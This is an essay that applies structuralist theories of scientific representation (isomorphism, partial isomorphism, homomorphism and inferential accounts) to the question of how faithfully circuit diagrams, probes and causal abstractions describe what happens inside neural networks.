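# Structuralist accounts of scientific representation and the faithfulness of interpretability

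## How a structure-preserving mapping could make one thing represent another

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. When a network processes a sentence or an image, each of its internal units takes a numerical value, called its activation. A circuit is a set of units and connections that researchers single out as doing a particular job, and a circuit diagram draws it as boxes joined by arrows. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input, such as the tense of a verb, from the activations. Researchers also propose algorithms, step-by-step procedures that a network might be following. All of these are explanations of a network, and we can ask whether each one is true.

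A circuit diagram may have five boxes where the network has millions of units. What relation must hold between the boxes and the numbers in the network for the diagram to be right? Matching the network's outputs is too weak a test, since very different procedures can give the same outputs. It is harder to establish faithfulness, which is how far the explanation is true of what happens inside the network.

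Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar question, which is what ties a scientific model of, say, a gas or a rabbit population to its target, the thing the model is about. Structuralists answer that a model represents its target because some mapping preserves structure between the two. Such a mapping pairs the parts of one with the parts of the other so that specified relations carry over. Structuralists developed this answer mostly with physics in mind, and few authors have applied it to explanations of neural networks. The vocabulary can be confusing in that setting because engineers call the network a model, whereas in the philosophers' sense a diagram explaining the network is the model and the network is the target.

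### Three relations called representation

A circuit diagram represents a network. An activation represents something in the input, as when researchers say that a certain pattern of activation stands for the past tense. A whole network may also represent a phenomenon in the world, as a forecasting network might represent the atmosphere. The faithfulness of an explanation concerns the first of these relations, but explanations often involve the others too. For instance, researchers who use a probe result to explain a network are claiming that some activation represents some property.

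Philosophers of cognitive science have their own mapping account of how inner states represent. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism in which a structural correspondence between inner states and some outside domain helps to accomplish a task, and doubts that the notion can serve the purposes recent authors have for it. The mathematics is the same as in the philosophy of science, but here the system itself has to exploit the correspondence, rather than a scientist reading a diagram.

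Emily Sullivan argued in 2023 that whole neural networks represent phenomena much as highly idealised toy models do. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), Kieval replies that users of toy models map the model's parts onto features of the phenomenon, whereas scientists who apply an off-the-shelf network never do. Kieval would count a network as a scientific representation only if its designers had built theoretical knowledge of the phenomenon into its architecture. Kieval treats interpretability as a separate matter, because probes and similar tools aim primarily to explain the network and can succeed without giving anyone a usable representation of the world outside it.

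### Being a representation and being an accurate one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised May 2026) lists five problems that a theory of representation has to solve. The two that matter most for a circuit diagram are what makes one thing represent another and what makes a representation accurate. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom is wrong, but it is still a model of the atom. The entry therefore requires any theory of representation to classify an inaccurate representation as a misrepresentation, not as something that fails to represent.

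The philosopher Mauricio Suárez makes the same distinction with a graph of a bridge. One can ask what makes the graph represent the bridge truthfully and completely, or what makes it represent the bridge at all, however badly. Suárez thinks the second question comes first. Similarly, a circuit diagram with a wrong arrow still represents the network, though inaccurately. Concerns about faithfulness are concerns about accuracy, so a mapping might be a good standard of faithfulness even if it can't explain what makes the diagram represent the network at all.

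### From the semantic view to structuralism

Structuralism about representation grew out of a debate about what a scientific theory is. On the older, syntactic view, a theory was a set of axioms in a formal language, and correspondence rules defined each theoretical term through observations. For example, "mass" got its meaning from what one sees when dropping a ball from a tower. These rules connected the theory to the world, so philosophers didn't need a separate account of how theories represent until they abandoned the syntactic view, and the rules with it.

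The semantic view that replaced it treats a theory as a family of models, where a model is anything that makes the axioms true. Bas van Fraassen illustrates this in *The Scientific Image* (1980) with a miniature geometry. Its axioms require, among other things, that any two lines share at most one point and that every line contains at least two points. A simple figure of points and lines satisfies the axioms, and so does a certain seven-point geometry, so both are models of the theory. Such models are mathematical objects, and nothing in them refers to a planet or a gas. Most defenders of the semantic view took them to be structures in the logician's sense, and a structure-preserving mapping was the obvious way to reconnect them with the world.

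Van Fraassen's version starts from what he calls appearances, "the structures which can be described in experimental and measurement reports". On the common reading, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* follows, a theory represents successfully when these appearances are isomorphic to the empirical substructures of its models. Roughly, this means the two match part for part and relation for relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his mapping as an isomorphic embedding, which matches the target with part of the model and doesn't require the rest of the model to correspond to anything in the target.

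Critics drew from writings like these the unqualified thesis that a model represents its target if and only if the two are isomorphic. Hardly anyone has defended it in that form. Frigg (2006), in *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories*, attacks the thesis but admits that he extrapolated it from van Fraassen, French and others, none of whom had explicitly offered the semantic view as a theory of representation. By then, van Fraassen had already added that a user must intend the model to represent the target, and his 2008 book makes use central to his account. The thesis is still worth stating because the more careful versions are repairs to it.

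### Isomorphism and partial isomorphism

A structure is a pair ⟨U, R⟩, where U is a non-empty set of objects and R is one or more relations among them. The objects are mere placeholders. It makes no difference whether they are planets or neurons, only how many there are. A relation, likewise, is nothing beyond the list of objects that stand in it. Consider a small system with four parts, in which 1 and 2 each feed into 3, and 3 feeds into 4:

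U = {1, 2, 3, 4}, R = {1→3, 2→3, 3→4}

If we replaced "feeds into" with "stands to the left of" and the same three pairs stood in that relation, the structure would be the same. The definition therefore offers little to anyone interested in causes. Causal abstraction, a relation that researchers define through interventions on a network, requires more. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a part. In a real network, a part could be a single neuron, a layer or a pattern spread over many neurons, and each choice yields a different structure.

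Let the diagram be a second structure ⟨V, S⟩. An isomorphism is a function f from U to V that pairs the parts off one to one, with none left over on either side, and for which

R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y))

for all x and y in U. (Relations among three or more objects get the same clause with longer lists.) A diagram isomorphic to the four-part system has four boxes and three arrows in the same arrangement. It is the system with new labels. An isomorphic diagram of a network with a billion connections would have a billion arrows, and nobody would learn much by looking at it.

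Scientists' models are rarely so complete, and often their users do not yet know which features carry over. In the billiard-ball model of a gas, the mass and velocity of the balls correspond to those of the molecules and the colour of the balls corresponds to nothing, while other features are undecided. To make room for this, French (2003), in *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation*, uses partial structures, and for their definition he refers to a 1990 paper that he wrote with Newton da Costa. Each relation R splits into three sets that do not overlap and together cover every pair of objects:

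R = ⟨R₁, R₂, R₃⟩

R₁ contains the pairs for which the relation holds, R₂ the pairs for which it does not hold, and R₃ the pairs for which this is undetermined. A partial isomorphism is again a one-to-one pairing of all the parts, now with two clauses:

R₁(x, y) if and only if S₁(f(x), f(y))

R₂(x, y) if and only if S₂(f(x), f(y))

When R₃ and S₃ are both empty, the mapping is an ordinary isomorphism. French applies this framework to Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which combined classical and quantum physics inconsistently. He places the model's stationary states, in which an electron circles the nucleus without radiating, in R₃ because physicists at the time understood them only partly, if at all.

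French does not discuss neural networks, but a half-finished circuit diagram looks much like a partial structure. Researchers have confirmed some connections, ruled out others and not yet tested the rest. Many diagrams show both ruled-out and untested connections as blank space, so marking the difference would improve them. Partial isomorphism is of limited use here for two reasons. Since the three sets include all the pairs, matching the first two forces the undetermined pairs to match as well, so the gaps in the diagram have to line up with gaps in the description of the network. The pairing is also one to one, so a box cannot stand for a group of units, although most boxes in circuit diagrams do.

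### Homomorphism and a four-part example

Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, drops the one-to-one requirement and rests the structural account on homomorphism. In the standard sense, a homomorphism from the system to the diagram is a function f that gives every part of the system exactly one box and satisfies a single condition:

if R(x, y), then S(f(x), f(y))

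Logicians also call this condition completeness. Several parts may share a box. Suppose someone draws the four-part system as a chain of three boxes, p→q→r, and let f send 1 and 2 to p, 3 to q and 4 to r. The arrows 1→3 and 2→3 both land on p→q, and 3→4 lands on q→r. Every arrow in the system has its counterpart, so f is a homomorphism. It is not an isomorphism, because four parts cannot pair off with three boxes. The diagram has lost the difference between 1 and 2 and kept the order in which things happen, which is roughly what one hopes for from a summary. (Had 1 also fed into 2, completeness would have required an arrow from p to itself.)

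If we add a false arrow, p→r, to the diagram, a reader would wrongly infer that 1 or 2 can influence 4 without going through 3. But f is still a homomorphism, because completeness requires only that every arrow in the system map to an arrow in the diagram, and adding an arrow doesn't change that. Even if we drew every possible arrow between the boxes, in both directions, f would still be a homomorphism.

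Ruling out invented arrows takes a further condition, and Bartels has one. Pero and Suárez (2015), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, set out his definition and point out that it is stronger than the textbook notion, because it adds two clauses to completeness:

if S(f(x), f(y)), then R(x, y)

for every box b in V, there is a part x in U with f(x) = b

Bartels calls the first clause faithfulness. The word is narrower here than in interpretability, since it concerns only relations that appear in the model and are missing from the target. This clause rules out the false arrow p→r, which would require 1→4 and 2→4, because the system has neither. The other clause, surjectivity, rules out boxes that correspond to nothing in the system. The original chain p→q→r meets all three conditions.

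Suppose that 2 did not feed into 3 in the real system. The arrow from the merged box p to q would then be true of 1 but false of 2, and the diagram would not be faithful in Bartels's sense. He allows a weaker version, minimal fidelity, which requires only that some of the parts behind the boxes stand in the relation. Under that standard the arrow may stay. A box in a circuit diagram that covers ten units would also pass if only one of them did what the diagram attributes to the box. Whether it should pass depends on what readers will take the box to mean.

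### Which way the mapping runs

All of this assumed a mapping from the system to the diagram, which is the usual direction among structuralists. In *The structural view of representation*, Ghins says that representation involves a transfer of structure from the target to the representing artefact, and that this transfer is necessary but not sufficient for a representation to succeed.

The mapping can also run from the diagram to the system. The function f has no inverse, because it sends both 1 and 2 to p, so we have to choose which of them p maps to. Let g send p to 1, q to 3 and r to 4. For g to be a homomorphism, it must map every arrow in the diagram to an arrow in the system. It does, since p→q maps to 1→3 and q→r maps to 3→4. If we add the false arrow p→r, g is no longer a homomorphism, because the system has no arrow 1→4, and choosing different parts would not help. But if we instead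 erase the true arrow q→r, g is still a homomorphism, while f is not, because the diagram no longer has an arrow for 3→4 to map to. In fact, g would be a homomorphism even if the diagram had no arrows, and it is one despite leaving out part 2.

| Diagram | Homomorphism from system to diagram | The same, with Bartels's added conditions | Homomorphism from diagram to system |
|---|---|---|---|
| p→q→r | holds | holds | holds |
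| False arrow p→r added | holds | fails | fails |
| True arrow q→r erased | fails | fails | holds |

General descriptions of homomorphism do not always distinguish mappings from model to target from mappings in the other direction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that homomorphisms allow parts and relations of the target to go unmapped, which is true of a mapping from model to target but not of one that starts from the target, as Bartels's does. The direction matters for circuit diagrams because they deliberately leave out most of the network. If the mapping must be defined on every unit in the network, a diagram will usually fail unless researchers first limit the target to a few components or include the remaining units in the diagram's boxes. A mapping from diagram to network allows the omissions but does not show whether any of them are important.

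### Content and target

None of these conditions settles which system a diagram is about. Two streams that join to form a river, which then runs into a lake, have the same structure as the four-part system, and p→q→r fits them equally well. Bartels accepts this and holds that homomorphism fixes only what a model potentially represents, which he calls its content. The content is all the structures of which the model is a homomorphic image. A separate mechanism picks out the actual target. This mechanism may be intentional, as when someone uses the model for a purpose, or causal, when natural processes link the model to one thing. Under the same theory, a circuit diagram in interpretability would be about the network and not the river because researchers drew it from measurements on the network and use it to reason about the network.

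Separating content from target also lets Bartels describe error. A second network might be like the first but have a real shortcut from 1 to 4. No homomorphism leads from it to the chain p→q→r, so it lies outside the diagram's content. If researchers still put the diagram forward as an account of that network, they make the network its target, and the diagram misrepresents it. If a third network has the same shortcut but nobody ever meant the diagram to describe it, the diagram does not represent it at all. Bartels calls homomorphism the necessary condition of *correct* representation, and Pero and Suárez focus on the gap this leaves, since the mechanism made the diagram about the second network without any homomorphism.

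## What Suárez and other critics object to, and how structuralists reply

If a diagram can be about a network even when there is no homomorphism from the network to the diagram, something else must make the diagram about that network. Suárez (2003) had already argued for this on more general grounds in *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism*. He rejects theories that reduce representation to a similarity or an isomorphism between two things and treat users' purposes as inessential.

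### Means and constituents

Suárez distinguishes the means of representation from its constituents. A relation between a model and its target is the means while someone is actively considering it to learn about the target by reasoning about the model. It is the constituent if it is necessary and sufficient for the model to represent the target. An engineer who measures a scale model to work out the proportions of a bridge is using similarity of shape as the means. If the engineer later used the same model to choose a paint colour, the means would change, but the model would still represent the same bridge.

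The argument from variety concerns the means of representation. Besides the scale model, Suárez considers a graph of a bridge, which people use to reason about the bridge through the geometrical structure the two share. He also considers the billiard-ball model of a gas and an equation from quantum mechanics for a particle whose position someone is measuring. He concludes that neither similarity nor isomorphism covers all four cases.

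Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, replies that isomorphism and homomorphism are kinds of similarity, since two things that share a structure are similar in that respect. Chakravartty argues that the equation resembles the particle in what its chalk marks mean, although the marks themselves are nothing like a particle. Someone who has learned the mathematics reads them as trajectories through a space of possible states, and these trajectories share features with the states of the particle.

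This rescues similarity by making it very general, but it doesn't help anyone who wants isomorphism in particular to account for every case of representation. Interpretability results vary just as widely. A circuit diagram has an obvious structure of boxes and arrows, but a probe result may be a single sentence, such as the claim that a layer carries information about tense.

### Symmetry, and equations in the sand

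Suárez's other arguments concern the constituents of representation, and one of them is that isomorphism has logical properties that representation lacks. Isomorphism is symmetric, so if A is isomorphic to B, then B is isomorphic to A. Everything is also isomorphic to itself. Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X represents the pope, but the pope does not represent the portrait, nor does the portrait represent itself. Isomorphism is also transitive, so if A is isomorphic to B and B to C, then A is isomorphic to C. Representation need not be transitive. Suárez holds that Francis Bacon's variation on the portrait represents Velázquez's painting and not the pope.

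The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar objection against resemblance, and French answers it by pointing out that scientists model a phenomenon *as* something, for example a gas as a system of billiard balls. This does supply a direction, since a scientist who does this isn't also modelling billiard balls as a gas. But the direction comes from what the modeller does with the two things, and the isomorphism between them remains symmetric.

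Bartels's account does a little better, because a homomorphism need not run both ways. Under his conditions the four-part system maps onto the chain p→q→r, but the chain's three boxes cannot cover four parts, so it cannot map back onto the system. The other two problems remain. Every structure maps onto itself, and if a network maps onto a detailed diagram and that diagram maps onto a rough one, the network also maps onto the rough one. Bartels answers the logical objections with his distinction between content and target, under which homomorphism has to determine only the content.

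The same examples suggest that isomorphism is not sufficient for representation. Two printed copies of a circuit diagram are isomorphic, but neither represents the other. French resists even the claim that isomorphism is insufficient. He imagines wind and sea carving the Lorentz transformations into a beach. These equations of special relativity convert one observer's measurements into those of another observer in relative motion. Most people would deny that a face formed this way represents anybody, because nobody intended it to, but French suggests that the equations are different. He argues that a painting is a particular object, whereas the theory of relativity is not the same thing as the ink in Einstein's draft or in a photocopy of the published paper, so it should not matter how a given set of marks came about.

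Chakravartty suspects that we read the grooves as physics only because we already intend to use marks of that shape for that purpose. If they are about relativity for some other reason, French needs to explain what that reason is. Bartels's causal mechanisms might provide that explanation, as in his example of photography, where the object helps to produce the image. Chakravartty thinks that photographs, too, depend on what people intend imaging technology to do. One could reply the same way about software that searches a network for circuits and draws the diagram unattended, since people wrote it to describe networks.

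Most structuralists do not need to refute the charge of non-sufficiency. Chakravartty finds it puzzling because the theories in question rarely claimed sufficiency, and their defenders could always assume that a user's intentions play a part. Frigg objects that adding intentions merely restates the problem, which was to explain how a scientist turns one thing into a representation of another. That is a fair complaint about a theory of what representation is, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether a diagram is accurate.

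### Whether representation needs a mapping at all

Suárez uses Picasso's *Guernica* to argue that isomorphism is not necessary for representation. The painting represents both the pain of the town's inhabitants and the threat of fascism in Europe, and nobody could put the canvas into one-to-one correspondence with both. French replies with the philosopher Malcolm Budd's account, in which a viewer sees the structure of a painted surface as isomorphic to the structure of a visual field. The isomorphism holds only at some level of detail, so a black-and-white drawing can leave out colour without depicting its subject as colourless. Budd's account explains how distorted figures can depict people, but it is harder to see how it covers the threat of fascism, which has no particular look. A painting is also weak evidence about science, and French himself warns against carrying conclusions from one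 to the other.

Similarity is too easy a condition to meet, because any two things share some property. Its defenders therefore have to restrict it to relevant similarities, and Suárez points out that defining these as the respects in which the model represents the target would be circular. Chakravartty lets the users of a representation decide which similarities are relevant. In interpretability, the research question often determines which ones are. For example, someone who asks which units feed into which can ignore where the computer stores the units' values.

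Chakravartty also gives a positive argument that a model must share something relevant with its target to represent it. Scientists draw conclusions about a target by studying a model, and if the two had nothing relevant in common, any true conclusion would be a miracle. This is persuasive when the inferences succeed, but it gives no reason to think that a model whose users get everything wrong must share anything relevant with its target.

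Models that are nearly right pose a separate problem. Newtonian mechanics without relativistic corrections predicts planetary motions that differ slightly from the observed ones. Suárez points out that the interesting question is how far the predictions miss, and requiring only that a model be similar to its target doesn't help answer it. Requiring isomorphism seems to help even less, because isomorphism either holds or does not.

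Chakravartty treats claims of isomorphism as approximations, much as scientific realists call theories true while admitting they are idealised. Two planets can share the property of having a mass within δ of m, and a model and its target can share such a property. Someone still has to choose δ, and a sensible choice depends on what the model is for. In *How Theories Represent* (2011), Otávio Bueno and French answer Suárez's challenges with partial structures and partial mappings. These suit relations that scientists have not yet settled, but they do not measure the size of a known error.

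### Pero and Suárez on homomorphism

Bartels hoped that homomorphism would leave room for misrepresentation. Pero and Suárez argue that only his representational mechanism, the intention or causal process that picks out a target, explains misrepresentation. Neither of the two networks with a shortcut from 1 to 4 maps onto the chain p→q→r, so homomorphism cannot explain why the chain misrepresents one and does not represent the other. Because the mechanism can pick out a target that lacks the homomorphism, they conclude that homomorphism is not necessary for representation.

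This criticism applies to Bartels's occasional claim that a model represents a target only if it is a homomorphic image of the target, but not to his more careful claim that homomorphism is necessary for *correct* representation.

People can also pick the wrong target from among those that fit. Suppose two separately trained networks share the four-part structure. Researchers drew the diagram from the first, but a colleague who has mixed up the files thinks it is about the second. Suárez calls this mistargeting. Comparing the structures will not expose the mistake, because both networks map onto the diagram equally well. For the same reason, the colleague's conclusions about which parts feed into which will be true, but only by luck.

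Pero and Suárez then distinguish three kinds of inaccuracy, using the billiard-ball model of a gas. The model *abstracts* when it leaves out something true of the target. Gases expand freely, for instance, and nothing in a system of colliding balls corresponds to this. It *pretends* when it adds something false, since billiard balls are hard and shiny and molecules are neither. It *simulates* when it does both about the same elements. Their example is viscosity, which the model makes dependent on the size and shape of the container, although experiments show that it depends on the density and temperature of the gas. With f as the mapping from the target to the model, the definitions for a two-place relation are:

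abstraction: R(x, y) holds for some x and y, but S(f(x), f(y)) does not

pretence: S(f(x), f(y)) holds for some x and y, but R(x, y) does not

In the four-part example, erasing the arrow q→r is abstraction and adding the false arrow p→r is pretence. Simulation requires two relations, such as inhibition and excitation. If 3 inhibits 4 but the diagram shows q exciting r, the diagram omits a real inhibition and adds a false excitation between the same two parts.

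Completeness contradicts abstraction outright, and Bartels's faithfulness contradicts pretence in the same way. His weaker standard, minimal fidelity, permits some pretence.

| Mapping | Abstraction | Pretence | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Homomorphism with Bartels's added conditions | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| The same, with minimal fidelity | ruled out | partly allowed | ruled out |
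| Standard homomorphism, system to diagram | ruled out | allowed | ruled out |
| Standard homomorphism, diagram to system | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |

The last row is not from Pero and Suárez, who consider only mappings from the target to the model. It still fits their conclusion that every mapping fails to accommodate at least one kind of inaccuracy. Their summary also lists a weakened isomorphism as allowing abstraction, but this is a slip, because the weakened version still includes completeness. They give most weight to abstraction because, they argue, nearly all scientific models leave things out. Their objection about abstraction does not apply to a mapping from diagram to system.

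Bartels would relax completeness so that a model may omit some of the target's parts and relations. Pero and Suárez reply that a condition that permits any omission at all is not a condition, and that the function may then no longer be defined on the whole target. They are right about unlimited omission, but a modeller can state in advance which parts and relations a model is meant to cover and require completeness for those. A diagram of the components that a network uses for one task would not fail this test for leaving out the components it uses for another.

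### Accounts that begin with use

The central thesis of van Fraassen's 2008 book, *Scientific Representation: Paradoxes of Perspective*, is that one thing represents another only when people use, make or take it to represent the other as being a certain way. A pattern of boxes and arrows would therefore represent nothing until someone used, made or took it as a representation, however well it matched a network.

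A bare requirement of use would let anything represent anything, since people can always agree that a pen stands for a city. Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, adds a second requirement. For A to represent B:

1. the representational force of A must point to B, and
2. A must allow competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about B.

When A represents B, A's representational force is its capacity to lead competent and informed people to consider B. This force depends on how people intend to use A, so a spiral staircase can represent a spring in one setting and the structure of DNA in another.

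Suárez uses "specific" to mean that an arbitrary sign would not have served just as well. He imagines a sheet of paper representing the sea and two pens representing ships. By moving the pens, one can work out that the ships may cross paths and collide. If the pens represented the sea and the paper the ships, the arrangement would be much less informative. A circuit diagram with a wrong arrow meets both conditions, because it leads researchers to think about the network and lets them draw conclusions about it. Neither condition requires all the conclusions to be true.

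Suárez offers the two conditions as necessary and does not look for a deeper relation behind them. He defends this view at length in *Inference and Representation* (2024). Brewer and Carrera, in their review *Mauricio Suárez, Inference and Representation*, find that the book's main theoretical claims mirror those of the earlier paper. Suárez holds in the book that scientists use many different relations between models and targets, that this variety helps them assess accuracy, and that nothing metaphysically deep unites the relations. A structure-preserving mapping is one means among several. Suárez declines to give a general explanation of why some models yield true conclusions and others do not. Chakravartty thinks similarity explains this.

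*Neural representations* (Astobiza, 2025) uses findings from neuroscience and artificial intelligence to argue that the inferential account is insufficient for neural representations, which Astobiza takes to be embodied in the physical and functional properties of neural systems. The challenge concerns states inside a brain or network that stand for something else, such as a pattern of activation said to represent the past tense. It is unclear who the competent and informed user of such a pattern would be. A circuit diagram does have users, and the challenge gives no reason to doubt Suárez's account of how the diagram represents a network.

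Gabriele Contessa's 2007 theory gives a fuller account of accuracy. Contessa calls something an epistemic representation of a target if a user takes it to stand for the target and interprets its parts in terms of the target's parts. This interpretation licenses inferences from the representation to the target. The representation is completely faithful if all the conclusions of these inferences are true of the target, and partially faithful if only some are.

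This sense of "faithful" is much broader than Bartels's, and it comes close to what interpretability researchers want to know if the inferences are about the inside of the network and not only its outputs. It also makes faithfulness depend on how people read the diagram. If researchers erase the true arrow q→r and tell readers to infer nothing from blank space, the diagram can still be completely faithful, because it licenses no false conclusion. If readers may take a blank to mean no connection, the same diagram is wrong. A diagram can therefore be completely faithful while leaving out nearly everything.

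### Mappings as tests of accuracy

The strongest of these objections concern what makes one thing represent another. Chakravartty thinks it is a matter of convention whether a hopelessly inaccurate model counts as a representation. A model of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, could be called a failed representation or no representation at all. Chakravartty proposes that those who separate representation from accurate representation treat the structural theories as theories of accuracy, and thinks the theories lose nothing by the change. Pero and Suárez largely agree, though they criticize the structural theories. They allow that a structural account may well be needed to assess how accurate or faithful a model is, at least where both the model and the target have suitable structural descriptions.

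The failures in the table become useful when a mapping is used to test accuracy. Requiring a mapping rules out inaccurate models, which is a defect in a theory of representation, since such a theory has to allow for them, but is what a test of accuracy should do.

Contessa's definition helps show which of a reader's conclusions are true when a mapping passes such a test. Suppose readers take an arrow between two boxes to mean that every part the first box stands for feeds into every part the second stands for, and a missing arrow to mean that none of the first box's parts feeds into any of the second's. If the mapping satisfies Bartels's faithfulness condition, every conclusion they draw from an arrow is true. If it satisfies completeness, every conclusion they draw from a missing arrow is true. If readers take an arrow to mean only that some part feeds into some other part, minimal fidelity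 is enough to make their conclusions from arrows true.

These guarantees cover only the relation that the mapping preserves, and they depend on a correct description of the network's parts and connections. They don't cover the effects of changing a part unless the preserved relation is causal. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find those effects.

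## Circuit diagrams and algorithms as mappings of a network

Causal abstraction builds interventions into a mapping so that the mapping covers the effects of changing a part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, implements an algorithm. They start from the philosopher David Chalmers's requirement that the causal relations among a system's parts be "isomorphic" to the transitions between the states of an abstract machine. They propose causal abstraction as a precise version of this relation that lets the algorithm be much coarser than the system.

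### Intervening on a network and on an algorithm

A causal model, in their sense, is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. Both a network and an algorithm fit this description. The network's variables are its inputs and activations, and its functions come from its learned weights. The algorithm's variables are the intermediate values it computes, such as whether two items are the same.

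We call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, we can compute all the values in order, starting from the inputs. Run(L) is the set of all these values. An intervention i replaces some of the functions with constants, for example by holding one unit at 0.5, and Lᵢ is the network after this change. Choosing an input is also an intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

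Causal abstraction needs two maps. The alignment map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state. Together, the maps must cover every state and intervention of the algorithm that the comparison includes, but they need not translate every state and intervention of the network.

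### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. Given two pairs of items, the correct answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, the question is whether (x₁=x₂)=(x₃=x₄). An obvious algorithm first computes B₁, whether x₁ equals x₂, then B₂, whether x₃ equals x₄, and finally whether B₁ equals B₂.

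Their network, which they built by hand, has two hidden layers of four units. The first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁−x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂−x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃−x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄−x₃)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. At most one unit in each pair is above 0, so h₁+h₂ equals |x₁−x₂|, which we can call a, and h₃+h₄ equals |x₃−x₄|, or b. The second layer computes ReLU(a−b), ReLU(b−a), a and b, and the output combines them:

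y = ReLU(|a−b| − 0.99(a+b))

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". If both pairs match, a and b are 0 and so is the output. If neither matches, the sum inside the brackets is −1.98 and the output is again 0. If only one pair matches, the output is 0.01.

Under the alignment map, B₁ is "same" when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ is "same" when h₃ and h₄ are equal. In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove that any alignment of this kind combines three operations. This one uses all three: it drops variables (the second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm), merges variables (h₃ and h₄ together make up B₂) and merges values (h₃=1, h₄=0 and h₃=0, h₄=1 both count as "different").

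An interchange intervention, or activation patching, can test the alignment by setting part of the network to the value it would have on a different input. On the input (0,0,1,0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so h₃ is 1, h₄ is 0 and the output is 0.01, "no". On (0,0,0,0), h₃ and h₄ are both 0. If we run (0,0,1,0) again but set h₃ and h₄ to their values on (0,0,0,0), the output becomes 0, "yes". The corresponding step in the algorithm is to change B₂ to "same", which also changes the answer to "yes". Every such swap in this network agrees with the algorithm, because a and b can only be 0 or 1 and the network handles all four combinations correctly.

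Other interventions can break the agreement. Suppose we keep x₁ and x₂ at 0 and set h₃ and h₄ both to 1. Because h₃ and h₄ are equal, the alignment map would set B₂ to "same" and the algorithm would answer "yes". But b is now 2, and the network outputs 0.02, which means "no". No input can produce this state, so the alignment map has to leave it untranslated. Geiger and colleagues note that this kind of abstraction requires agreement only on interventions constrained by what happens on actual inputs. Even perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the network would do in a state outside that range.

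### Causal abstraction as a homomorphism

Geiger and colleagues cite neither French nor Bartels, but their condition has the form of a homomorphism. Let R(i, s) hold when running the network under intervention i leaves it in state s, and let S be the same relation for the algorithm. The condition then becomes

if R(i, s), then S(ω(i), τ(s))

This is Bartels's completeness, with ω and τ together serving as the function f. The mapping here preserves what happens when someone changes a part, whereas the one in the earlier four-part example preserved only which part feeds into which. A diagram with all the right arrows could therefore still fail if it showed the wrong effects for them.

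Bartels's surjectivity also holds, since the maps reach everything in the algorithm. His strict faithfulness fails because two network states that differ only in the second hidden layer have the same translation, but an intervention leads to just one of them. His weaker standard, minimal fidelity, is enough here. Every intervention on the algorithm corresponds to at least one on the network, and all the network interventions that share a translation lead to states that translate as the algorithm predicts.

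The maps may leave out parts of the network, but researchers have to specify which interventions the maps cover. This requirement answers Pero and Suárez's complaint about functions that are not defined on the whole target.

### When only some of the tests agree

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports checking every interchange intervention on a somewhat larger handmade network that compares shapes. Three shapes in four positions give only 81 inputs, but 531,441 ways to swap in both intermediate values at once. A language model has too many possible swaps to try them all, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

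*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100% accuracy as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate abstraction. This standard for exact abstraction is slightly too lenient, because a sample can miss failures and accuracy covers only the final outputs, whereas the exact condition covers every variable in the algorithm.

It is still much stricter than ordinary accuracy. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a small network that computes "x₁ and x₂" correctly on every input but stores the two inputs in rotated form, as y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. It outputs "true" when 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ equals 2 (the figures are rounded). Suppose we align y₁ with x₁, run the network on (0,1) and swap in the value of y₁ from (1,0). In the algorithm, this swap makes both inputs 1, so the output should be "true". The network's sum is about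 1.77, so it outputs "false". If we first undo the rotation, the same test succeeds. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) likewise describes a network with perfect outputs that fails an interchange test under one alignment.

Trained networks can also need a rotation. Geiger and colleagues report that, in earlier work on a network trained to compare pairs, researchers could not match groups of units directly to B₁ and B₂, but succeeded after rotating a hidden layer. A match is less impressive when more complicated translations are allowed, because they make it easier to find.

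### What a circuit's faithfulness score measures

Many circuit diagrams don't come with a complete algorithm. Researchers pick out some units and connections and check whether these can do the job without the rest, which they ablate, meaning that they replace its activations with stand-in values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common formula for the result, which interpretability researchers call faithfulness in a narrower sense than the one used so far:

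faithfulness score = (circuit − ablated baseline) / (full network − ablated baseline)

Each term is an average measure of performance, such as how much higher the network scores the right answer than a wrong one. The ablated baseline is the performance when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gets 3.0, the baseline is 0.6 and the full network gets 3.6, the score is (3.0 − 0.6)/(3.6 − 0.6), or 0.8.

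The arrows in a circuit are connections that the network really has, so they already give a mapping from the diagram to the system. A faithfulness score close to 1 is evidence that the omitted parts matter little for the task and kind of ablation tested.

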